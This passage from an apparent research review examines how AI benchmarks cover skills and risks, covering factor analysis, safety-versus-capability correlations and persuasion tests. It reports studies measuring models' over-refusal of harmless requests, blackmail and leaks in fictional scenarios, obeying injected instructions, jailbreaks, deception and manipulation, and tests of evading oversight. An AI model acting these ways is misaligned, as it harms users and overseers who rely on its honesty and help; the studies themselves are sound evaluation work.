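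Wang and colleagues collected 43 agentic benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks and sampled 10,288 of the tasks. They had GPT-5 assign each task to all the job families and activities it involved. On 90 tasks that two people also labelled, agreement was about 90%.

The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a family that accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Other families had very few tasks, even though people do most of the work on computers:

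| Job family | Digital share of the work | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The benchmarks' coverage of work activities was just as lopsided. Getting information and working with computers dominated the tasks, but they make up only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each job is weighted by the activity's importance to it. Interacting with others, which is part of almost every job, hardly appeared. Wang and colleagues attribute this to convenience, since benchmark designers favour work they can describe in a written instruction and check automatically.

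Despite these gaps, Wang and colleagues report that the benchmarks cover 85.4% of skills, or 35 of the 41 activities. The figure is high because an activity counts as covered if even one task involves it. A collection with 960 programming tasks and one task for each of the other 40 activities would score 100%. About a third of the tasks also received four or more activity labels, so a single task can cover several activities.

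Labelling errors can raise the coverage figure further. If GPT-5 wrongly assigned an untested activity to one task in a thousand, about ten of the 10,288 tasks would have that label, and the activity would almost certainly count as covered. Even with correct labels, one task is far too few for a skill to appear as a factor.

Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, found much lower coverage of the same 41 activities. Hudson assigned 452 public benchmarks to the activities, and they covered only 24. The other 17 were physical and managerial, including operating vehicles, coaching, staffing, negotiating, and resolving conflicts. Two activities, processing information and making decisions, had more than 300 benchmarks each.

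The gap between 35 and 24 covered activities is probably due more to labelling than to the benchmarks. Hudson assigned whole benchmarks according to the work they mainly test, while Wang and colleagues labelled individual tasks. Under their method, GDPval's 220 professional tasks cover 24 activities, as many as Hudson found for all 452 benchmarks. SWE-bench has ten times as many tasks as GDPval but covers seven activities. The number of covered skills is therefore imprecise, but both audits found little coverage of dealing with other people.

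Hudson's claim that no public language-model benchmark provides evidence on the 17 missing activities is too strong for negotiation. Wang and colleagues' collection includes Sotopia, in which models act out social situations, including negotiations. Hudson took benchmarks from LLM Stats, a website that gathers published results, so a test that developers rarely report could easily be missing or go unnoticed. For negotiation, the obstacle seems to be running a test on many models rather than building one.

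### Benchmarks and lists of dangers

Other audits start from regulators' concerns. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act, which is for developers of the most capable models, lists 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies that could lead to large-scale harm. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked 194,955 benchmark questions against this list. They labelled the questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, after comparing its labels with those of experts on a sample of 597.

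None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research, or whether models would collude with each other. Only five tested autonomy. By contrast, more than 100,000 questions counted as tests of the tendency to make things up, mainly because Prandi and colleagues' method treats a wrong answer to a factual question as made up.

The zeros are limited evidence of a gap in safety testing, because all the questions came from six question-answering benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues chose five that large developers often report, including MMLU, and added Humanity's Last Exam. They left out tests of coding and mathematics as having little direct relevance to safety. Exams are unlikely to include questions on evading oversight. The audit shows that a developer can't assess these dangers with popular exams, but other tests for them may exist.

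The summary by type of risk also depends on generous labelling. The 88.2% of questions reported as bearing on harmful manipulation include every question about bias or made-up facts. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, tested the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

Tests exist for some of the missing dangers. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) collects 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks for the Code's four main risks, including loss of control over AI systems. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists 40 benchmarks for agents, nine of them mainly about interactions between agents.

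Even this specialised collection of 40 benchmarks has gaps. All nine multi-agent benchmarks run in closed test environments, and none tests how one agent's failure spreads to others in a system in real use. None of the 40 checks whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it summarises a long history to save space. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 81% test only for risks their designers had already identified, for example by sending a fixed list of harmful requests.

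### From a test to a column in the score matrix

Once a test exists, someone has to run it on enough models. The leaderboard that Zhu analysed has a single operator, Artificial Analysis, which runs all the tests itself. Even so, the number of models with a score varies enormously:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Configurations with a score, out of 548 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 513 |
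| τ²-Bench | Using tools to help a simulated customer | 428 |
| MMMU-Pro | Questions with images | 204 |
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | Command-line tasks | 121 |
| GDPval | Professional tasks | 117 |
| τ³-Banking | Multi-step banking requests | 112 |
| APEX-Agents | Work-like tasks for agents | 26 |

Zhu required each benchmark to have scores for at least 60 models, which removed APEX-Agents. MMMU-Pro was also left out, so the battery lost its only test with images and one of its five tests of paid work. Zhu set the rule before looking at any scores, so the benchmarks were not picked to suit the result. Such a rule can still bias the battery if unusual tests tend to have scores for fewer models.

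The rule has a good statistical basis. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval of about 0.14 to 0.74, so APEX-Agents could have been nearly unrelated to the other tests or closely tied to them. With 60 models, the interval narrows to about 0.28 to 0.67.

Scores must also come from the same models. Artificial Analysis ran Terminal-Bench v2.1, GDPval and τ³-Banking on mostly the same models, so at least 103 of its 548 models had all three scores. If it had chosen models for each test at random, only about five would have. Researchers who build a test of negotiation or persuasion usually choose their own models, so they can't count on such an overlap. Their results would be far more useful to factor analysts if they tested models that already have scores on the standard benchmarks.

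Some indexes reduce the influence of rare tests instead of removing them. Hudson weights each benchmark by the product of three numbers between 0 and 1: how well it separates the best models, what share of recent models have a score, and how recent those models are. In Hudson's example, a benchmark that separates models well (0.9) but has few scores (0.2), mostly from older models (0.3), gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054. If all three numbers were 0.9, its weight would be 0.729, more than thirteen times as large.

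Hudson treats the share of models with a score on a benchmark as a measure of confidence, and acknowledges that this penalises niche tests that may be highly relevant. The penalty could also keep their coverage low, since developers have little reason to run a test that hardly affects their ranking.

### Why short written questions survive

Researchers can avoid missing scores by running every test themselves, but cost then limits which tests they include. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* takes this approach with 53 models. It excludes benchmarks that need human graders, so that scoring can be automated, and multi-turn benchmarks, to save computing power. It also excludes text in non-Latin scripts, which some of the models might not handle, and data that isn't publicly available. These rules leave out any test of bargaining over several rounds and any test that measures persuasion by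 its effect on people.

Automatic grading saves a lot of time. If 53 models each answer 1,000 questions and a person needs five minutes to grade an answer, grading this one benchmark would take about 4,400 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. Software can compare multiple-choice answers with a key in seconds. Testing models on conversations also takes a lot of computation. A model that rereads the whole exchange before each reply processes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 turns of text in a 20-turn conversation. Developers can reduce this by storing earlier calculations, but the conversation still takes much more computation than a single question.

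Short questions also give more precise scores for the same money. If a model succeeds half the time, its score has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points on 1,000 questions and 17 points on nine long projects. Wang and colleagues had nine projects from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance work. Random error of that size weakens correlations, so even a well-designed test of long projects can look unrelated to other tests.

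Tests with an opponent pose a further difficulty because scores depend on which opponent the model faced. If the designers replace an outdated opponent with a stronger one, they have to retest all the earlier models or give up comparing them with new ones.

Many automatically graded benchmarks now go beyond multiple choice and use a language model to grade free-form answers. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* accepts these benchmarks. Such grading should make it easier to test writing or advice, but it doesn't help where the result depends on how a real person reacts.

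### Rating what each question demands

The audits described so far label tasks by topic or occupation. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead rated how much of each ability a question requires. Their method, ADeLe, shows what a battery covers without using correlations between models.

ADeLe has 18 scales, each running from 0 (not needed) to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. A question about a story in which Sally looks for her marble in the wrong place, because Anne moved it while Sally was away, might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

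GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on the scales. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people, averaging 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the benchmarks received a rating of 0 for both understanding other minds and spatial reasoning. Only about 300 questions could be used to measure how well models understand other minds.

The ratings also showed that benchmarks often don't test what their names suggest. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also draws considerably on several other abilities. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty, so they can't distinguish between models whose ability exceeds what the questions require.

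Zhou and colleagues then measured the abilities of 15 language models. To measure knowledge of natural science, for example, they used only questions that were rated no higher on any other demand, and found the level at which each model would succeed half the time. For Llama-3.1-405B, this was 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower the model's percentage score, but its ability would stay at 4.3. Adding or removing other models doesn't change a model's ability score either, but can change every loading in a factor analysis.

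Zhou and colleagues tested the scales by using the ratings to predict which questions each model would get right. The table gives the probability that the method assigns a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. These figures are averages across the models, with stronger models weighted more heavily. Guessing would score 0.5.

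| What was new to the predictor | Demand ratings | A language model trained to predict success |
|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings have a clear advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks, where a good prediction is most useful. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives about 88% accuracy on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That seems to come from the figures for single questions from familiar tasks (0.88 and 0.87), which aren't percentages of correct predictions. When the whole benchmark was new, the figures were 0.83 and 0.82.

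### What ADeLe's developers say against factor analysis

In a later essay, the ADeLe Team argues that factor analysis needs a stable population of test-takers and a diverse set of tests, and that AI research has neither. A skill that all current models have, or all lack, produces no factor, but a factor may emerge if models in the next generation differ from each other on that skill. The team blames changing models and narrow batteries for the factor studies' conflicting findings of one, two or three dimensions. Differences in method also contributed, as the eight factors found by Maimon and colleagues show.

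This criticism is fair, and ADeLe avoids part of the problem. If every model could handle social questions only up to level 2, ADeLe would still score each of them at about 2 for social ability, while a factor analysis would find no social factor because the models wouldn't differ in that ability.

The team also argues, less convincingly, that models can't have only one to three underlying capabilities and also be "jagged", meaning surprisingly good at some tasks and bad at others. But models can be quite jagged even with a general factor. If that factor accounts for 75% of the variance in each test, two models with the same general level will still typically differ by about 0.7 standard deviations on any one test.

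ADeLe can't replace factor analysis, because two abilities can be defined separately and still rise and fall together across models. Zhou and colleagues found that six of their scales predicted success nearly as well as all 18, so the 18 scales are not evidence of 18 separate abilities. But the models' ability profiles do suggest more than one dimension. Larger models mainly had more knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step were better at logic and, more surprisingly, at questions about other minds.

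ADeLe also shares the gaps in existing benchmarks. Its first version covers only text and takes its questions from published benchmarks. Researchers can use the ratings to find that a collection has almost no social questions, but they still have to write the missing questions.

### Whether occupations are the right yardstick

A list of human jobs is arguably a poor guide to the skills of AI systems. O*NET divides work according to how people organise it, and a model may combine skills that no single person has. Some of the most worrying abilities, such as evading oversight, aren't part of anyone's job description. Employment is also a strange basis for deciding how many tests a skill should have. An analyst would learn more from two or three good tests of driving than from a hundred poor ones, however many people drive for a living. Wang and colleagues themselves note that programming ability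 can speed up work in many other fields, which is a good reason to test it more than in proportion to its 7.6% share of employment.

The objection weakens the percentages but not the evidence for the main gaps. The EU's list comes from concerns about risk, and the ADeLe scales come from research on human and animal psychology, yet both reveal some of the same omissions as O*NET. Prandi and colleagues found only 277 questions related to controlling physical systems, as well as the 642 on manipulation and persuasion. The ADeLe ratings showed that the benchmarks tested little spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds. The three audits are not fully independent, since they covered some similar exam-style benchmarks and all used language models for labelling. But three such different lists would be unlikely to reveal the same gaps if those gaps came only from the way O*NET classifies jobs.

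A more serious limitation is that none of these lists shows which missing skills would change the factors. Subject labels poorly predicted the correlations in Ilić and Gignac's data, so the 17 activities missing from Hudson's mapping could add several new dimensions or none.

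## What safety benchmarks and shared test formats add

Safety benchmarks show what can happen when researchers add a different kind of test to a capability battery. They test, for example, whether a model refuses to help with crimes, relies on stereotypes or repeats common misconceptions. Many are cheap to run, so researchers have scores for the same models on both kinds of test and can correlate them.

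### Which safety scores follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of safety and capability benchmarks, using 26 chat models. Their capability score was the first principal component of twelve capability benchmarks, which accounted for 70.8% of the variance. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer.

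About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, including ETHICS (0.82), which tests moral judgements about everyday situations, and TruthfulQA (0.81), which asks questions that invite common misconceptions. A typical capability benchmark in the battery correlates with the component at about √0.708, or 0.84, so these two track capability almost as closely as a typical capability benchmark does. "Safetywashing" means presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

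Tests of models' behaviour gave different results. More capable models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer (−0.67) and somewhat easier to jailbreak, or trick into giving harmful answers (−0.28 to −0.43). Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge measure capability and tests of behaviour often don't, but they warn against relying on this distinction without checking the correlations.

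Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) analyses single questions instead of whole benchmarks. Ai2, a research institute, used results from 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. The method extends the S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to several abilities. With two abilities, the usual form is

P(success) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

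Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, d is the question's difficulty, and a₁ and a₂ measure how strongly success depends on each ability. Success on a question with a₂ = 0 depends only on the first ability.

Ai2 didn't label the benchmarks by what they were meant to measure. The analysis still found two dominant dimensions that matched general reasoning and safety, and repeating it from scratch gave the same two. The table shows how some of the benchmark scores correlate with them. (Ai2's safety figures have the opposite sign, because the direction of such a dimension is arbitrary. Here, positive means safer.)

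| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answering hard exam questions | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| MATH | Solving competition problems | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| StrongReject | Refusing harmful requests | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests but answering harmless ones | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.06 |
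| WMDP | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | −0.21 |

BBQ is usually classed as a safety test, but its scores correlate with reasoning scores. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found the same pattern in a different set of 53 models, where BBQ's accuracy score had an average correlation 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). WMDP doesn't add a dimension either, because it is largely a knowledge test with the scoring reversed.

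The safety dimension is based mainly on a narrow set of tests. Six of the ten safety benchmarks correlate with it at 0.84 or more, and all six mainly test whether a model refuses harmful requests. If that dimension were all they shared, they would correlate with each other at about 0.78, and six such tests produce an eigenvalue of about 4.9. A second dimension was therefore almost certain to appear once Ai2 included them. Ai2 acknowledges that other benchmarks could produce other dimensions. Its models all date from March 2025 or earlier.

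### Safety tests that disagree with each other

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* examines whether benchmarks with the same label measure the same thing. The researchers collected 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks and assigned each benchmark one of eleven labels, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal. They dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings of models were unreliable, then compared the rankings on the other 48.

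Except for summarisation, the labels on capability benchmarks made little difference to how strongly the benchmarks correlated. A reasoning benchmark, for example, often correlated as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with other reasoning benchmarks. Safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated weakly with each other, and some pairs labelled bias, refusal or safety detection correlated negatively.

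The researchers also predicted models' answers to individual questions from two benchmarks at a time, once with a single ability for both and once with a separate ability for each. The table shows how much using separate abilities raised the prediction score, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
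| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

Over-refusal benchmarks reward AI models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. AI models that score well on refusal benchmarks tend to score badly on these, which accounts for the largest gain in the table. That gain isn't good evidence of two abilities, because a single tendency to refuse could raise one score and lower the other, and the single-ability model can't represent a trait with opposite effects.

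In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found the same conflict when they factor-analysed eight safety benchmarks with 134 models. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated with each other at 0.89 and with an over-refusal test at −0.67 to −0.77. Averaging such scores can be misleading, because a model that refused everything would average 83% across the battery's five refusal tests and one over-refusal test.

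A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted the data badly. Three factors explained 77%, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. One version of parallel analysis kept three factors and another kept two, and the researchers accept that they can't tell from their data which is right.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that safety benchmarks cover different kinds of harm rather than one underlying competence, so their scores need not correlate. Weak correlations between them therefore don't mean that the tests are bad.

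### How a shared format can strengthen a factor

A test score depends on both the skill being tested and how the test measures it. Campbell and Fiske (1959) therefore called each test a "trait-method unit" in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Tests of unrelated skills can correlate merely because they use the same format, which psychologists call a method effect.

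Suppose ten tests each measure a different skill, and any two of the skills correlate at 0.5. In each test, the skill accounts for 60% of the variance in models' scores, ability to handle the format for 30%, and random error for 10%. If every test has its own unrelated format, any two tests correlate at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the first component accounts for 37% of the variance. If all ten use the same format, the correlation rises to 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and the first component's share rises to 64%, even though the models' skills are the same.

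Most capability benchmarks consist of single written exchanges, so part of the general factor may be skill at understanding written instructions and answering in the expected form. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* contains an extreme example. In bAbI, a test of simple reasoning about stories, the correct answer to 52 of the 1,000 questions is a two-step route, such as west and then north, but the instructions specify a one-word answer. A model that follows the instructions gets these questions wrong, and 47 of the 53 models scored zero on all 52. The researchers excluded bAbI because of this kind of problem, but milder versions are harder to notice.

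Their best evidence of a method effect comes from tests of bias. A benchmark's scores for gender bias correlated more strongly with its own scores for racial bias than with other benchmarks' scores for gender bias, so the design of the test mattered more than the kind of bias.

They also ran a regression on benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, to see whether a shared label or a shared format better predicted the correlation between two benchmarks. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for label. When they defined format only by whether a language model graded the benchmark, the coefficients were 0.526 for format and −0.058 for label. But this second regression could hardly separate the effect of the grading from the difference between refusing requests and solving problems, because language models graded nearly all the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or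 comprehension ones. One multiple-choice refusal test did group with other multiple-choice tests, but its question-level results fitted separate abilities better.

The three safety factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found have a similar problem, because they coincide with three ways of grading:

| Factor | Benchmarks | Grading |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | Language model |
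| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Trained classifier or similarity scorer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching set phrases |

AdvBench may share a separate factor with Health-ORSC partly because both tests check for set phrases. Since AdvBench is an ordinary test of refusing harmful requests, one might expect it to share a factor with HarmBench instead.

The scoring rule can determine whether a test appears to measure capability. Ren and colleagues used two measures to score how well models' stated confidence matched their accuracy on MMLU. The Brier score, which also rewards correct answers, had a 0.96 correlation with accuracy, while a measure of only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.20.

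### A design that separates skill from format

To separate the two, researchers need to measure several skills in several formats. They could test mathematics, negotiation and spatial reasoning, each with multiple-choice questions, open written answers and multi-step tasks in a simulated environment. That makes nine tests, which they would run on the same models. Three averages would then matter:

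- **Same skill, different formats:** a high correlation suggests that the tests measure the skill.
- **Different skills, same format:** this correlation includes any method effect.
- **Different skills, different formats:** this correlation shows how closely the skills are related if the formats have little in common.

In an invented example by Campbell and Fiske, two traits correlate at 0.51 when measured the same way and 0.22 when measured differently. The difference between these correlations is an estimate of the method effect.

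They also reanalysed Robert L. Thorndike's 1936 study of a social intelligence test. Three of its parts, on memory, comprehension and vocabulary, had an average correlation of 0.28 with each other. They correlated more strongly with parts of a general mental alertness test, at 0.42 for the same kind of task and 0.33 for different kinds. The social test showed no sign of measuring a separate ability, and a new benchmark of social skill could fail in the same way.

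The high loadings of Terminal-Bench and τ-Bench suggest that the general factor is more than skill at exam questions, but it could still include a broader skill at written tasks.

That broader skill may be worth measuring. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that what researchers call a method is often meaningful in itself. Following written instructions is useful to anyone who uses a chatbot, but it would be an unwanted influence on scores in a test meant to predict how well a model controls a robot. Marsh and colleagues also warn that the standard statistical model for this design often fails to produce a usable solution, even on simulated data built to fit it. Comparing the averages directly avoids that problem.

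### What remains after controlling for capability

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied safety tests for agents, using up to 22 models. In R-Judge, a model labels records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in data it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. A fourth benchmark, AgentDojo, had results for only five models.

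They compared these scores with three other outcomes: success at customer service tasks in τ²-Bench, avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resisting jailbreaks. They measured capability by combining MMLU and GPQA Diamond, then removed its effect from the safety scores much as date adjustment removes a time trend. All figures are rank correlations.

| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
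|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, unadjusted | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge (share of safe records recognised) | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

Only the link between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance was clear, with a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Both test whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so the result supports a shared tendency to refuse but not a general safety factor. The other adjusted figures are inconclusive because the study had about 20 models and could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more. The link between capability and blackmail weakened to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues extended the sample to 40 models.

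In an earlier sample of only seven models, scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm correlated at −0.64, which misleadingly suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02, and parallel analysis retained no factors.

### A separate ability or a trained behaviour

Models that refuse more on one test usually refuse more on others, so refusal scores form a statistical dimension. That dimension could reflect an ability that capability benchmarks miss or a willingness to answer, which developers shape through training.

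The evidence mostly favours willingness over capability as the explanation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This raised the models' estimated standing on HarmBench by a median of 1.69 units, enough to raise the chance of refusal from 50% to 84% on a question with a slope of 1. An instruction to try harder is unlikely to improve a model's mathematics that much. Models from different developers also differ in ways that capability doesn't explain. In Wang and colleagues' larger sample, the developer accounted for roughly 34% of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and 57% in resisting jailbreaks.

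Safety scores still partly reflect ability, because a model has to recognise danger before it can respond sensibly. On R-Judge, accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated with MMLU scores at 0.71. The share of safe records that models recognised as safe, which a model can raise simply by calling everything safe, correlated at only 0.16. Ai2 found that scores on the harmless requests in the WildJailbreak benchmark depended more on reasoning than scores on the harmful ones did.

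A model can also score as safe because it lacks ability. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, and the safest of the 18 models by that measure was Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest on GPQA. It may have refused the tasks or been unable to finish them.

A dimension made up of refusal tests therefore shows that a general capability score can't predict how a model will behave. Such a dimension is weak evidence that the general factor misses an ability. Burnham's proposed test of an unusual skill would be better evidence, if all the models tried to succeed at it.

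## Persuasion, deception and lie detection

Persuasion, deception and lie detection all require another party, which few benchmarks include. These skills are therefore good candidates for Burnham's proposal to test models on something unusual. Such a test is hard to carry out, however, because some models decline to manipulate anyone and a model's score can depend on its opponent.

### Nine persuasion tests on the same models

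*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted nine published persuasion tests and ran them on fifteen models, from the small Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. In seven tests, the model tries to influence a listener simulated by GPT-4.1-mini. In the other two, it writes a text for another model to rate. A test counts as manipulative if success requires influencing the listener covertly, for example by deception, and as rational persuasion if open argument is enough.

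The last column of the table compares each test with general capability, which Dementaviciute and colleagues measured by averaging standardised scores on MMLU-Pro and IFEval.

| Test | What the model has to do | Type | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Raise support for a view on a social or political issue | Rational | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify preferring one debate argument to another | Rational | 0.65 |
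| Reduce Meat | Persuade someone to eat less meat | Rational | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a text more persuasive | Rational | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Get a listener to say a secret word without noticing | Manipulative | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant listener into a harmless request | Rational | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Play a con artist who asks for money | Manipulative | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Convince a listener of something false | Manipulative | −0.57 |
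| Mislead Debate | Argue for a wrong answer in a group debate | Manipulative | Not calculated (unreliable scores) |

The eight reliable tests mostly ranked models' persuasiveness differently. The average rank correlation between two tests was 0.25, and the highest was 0.73. Random error explains little of the difference, since correcting for it raised the average only to 0.29. The choice of models adds more uncertainty, giving the average an interval of 0.00 to 0.50. Most tests put the smallest models near the bottom but ranked the rest differently. Among the five most advanced models, the average correlation was zero.

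The five tests of rational persuasion correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.56 on average, but largely because they all correlate with capability. For example, the correlation between Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat is 0.56, almost exactly the product of their correlations with capability (0.90 × 0.63 = 0.57). Controlling for capability in the same way as for release date reduces it to −0.01. Across all eight tests, the same adjustment lowered the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.15.

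These results give little evidence of a separate persuasion factor that the usual batteries miss. A battery without tests of rational persuasion probably loses only a modest amount of information, but fifteen models are too few to be sure. With that sample size, a correlation of 0.58 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.10 to 0.84.

The manipulative tests, by contrast, barely correlated, averaging 0.03 with each other and 0.06 with the rational ones. Dementaviciute and colleagues tried eighteen ways of grouping the tests, and the split between rational and manipulative was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of groupings. But they also had direct evidence of why the manipulative tests correlated so weakly with each other.

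### Ability and willingness

A model's score on a persuasion test depends on its ability to persuade and its willingness to try when asked. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero, the same as an attempt that had no effect. Claude Fable 5.1 came first or second on four of the five tests of rational persuasion, and last or second to last on all three reliable tests of manipulative persuasion.

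One model's refusals can noticeably change a correlation in a sample this small. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked third on capability but refused every game of MakeMeSay. Without that model, the correlation between MakeMeSay and capability would be roughly 0.8 instead of 0.58. Excluding all refused or empty attempts raised the average correlation among the eight tests from 0.25 to 0.34.

Models also decline indirectly. In False Claim, a model has to write a paragraph supporting a wrong answer to a factual question. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. Counting both kinds of refusal, models declined between 12% (EXAONE-4.0.1-32B) and 84% (Claude Fable 5.1) of the requests. More capable models declined more often (rank correlation 0.76), and models that declined more often scored lower (−0.81).

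The original False Claim ranking mostly reflected which models were willing to mislead someone. When Dementaviciute and colleagues then scored only the paragraphs that argued as asked, the test ranked the models by capability, and its average correlation with the other tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38. GPT-5.6 Sol convinced the listener with 91% of these paragraphs, compared with a median of 63%.

This rescoring may favor Claude Fable 5.1, which argued as asked in only 16% of its paragraphs. Those paragraphs may have concerned the least obviously false claims, which are easier to make convincing. Comparing models only on claims they all argued for would be fairer, but might leave few claims. Developers can do better by testing a model before its final safety training.

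A persuasion test can have a low loading on the general factor because the skill is unrelated to general capability or because some models refused the task. Suppose five models rank in the same order on persuasion as on general capability, so the rank correlation is 1. If the most capable model refuses every time and scores zero, it falls to last place on persuasion and the correlation drops to 0. A skill unrelated to capability would give the same result. An analyst who sees only the final scores can't tell whether the low loading reflects a separate ability or a company's refusal policy, so developers of persuasion tests need to publish refusals separately.

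*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman et al., 2026) ranked six models by how often they manipulated in five simulated settings, including a debate and a sales task. The average rank correlation between settings was 0.055, and the most manipulative model in the debate was the least manipulative in sales. The individual correlations are very imprecise because there were only six models, but the study found no evidence of a general tendency to manipulate that one test could measure.

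### Persuading people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a percentage scale before and after talking with a model for an average of about nine minutes. The models argued positions on 707 issues, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

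A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a 1.59 percentage point increase in persuasion (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The increase was similar, at 1.83 points, among open models that Hackenburg and colleagues had post-trained identically. Post-training is the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Among models post-trained by their developers, the increase was only 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85).

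Differences in post-training may affect persuasiveness more than differences in scale. GPT-4o's March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. By the fitted trend, a hundredfold increase in scale would add only 3.19 points. Post-training aimed at persuasion raised the persuasive effect of the small model Llama-3.1-8B from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

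Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuasion with scale, not with benchmark scores, so their results don't give a loading. They suggest, however, that the loading would depend heavily on the models in the sample. Suppose a tenfold increase in scale adds 1.6 points and the effect of post-training has a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Scale and persuasion then correlate at 0.71 if the standard deviation of scale is a factor of ten, but at only 0.29 if it is a factor of two, as it might be among leading models.

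The test format also affects how persuasive a model appears. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), used only single messages. It found sharply diminishing returns to scale, with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. According to Dementaviciute and colleagues, most of the larger models' advantage in that study disappeared after an adjustment for basic competence, such as staying on topic. Single-message tests may therefore understate real differences between strong models.

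### Simulated listeners

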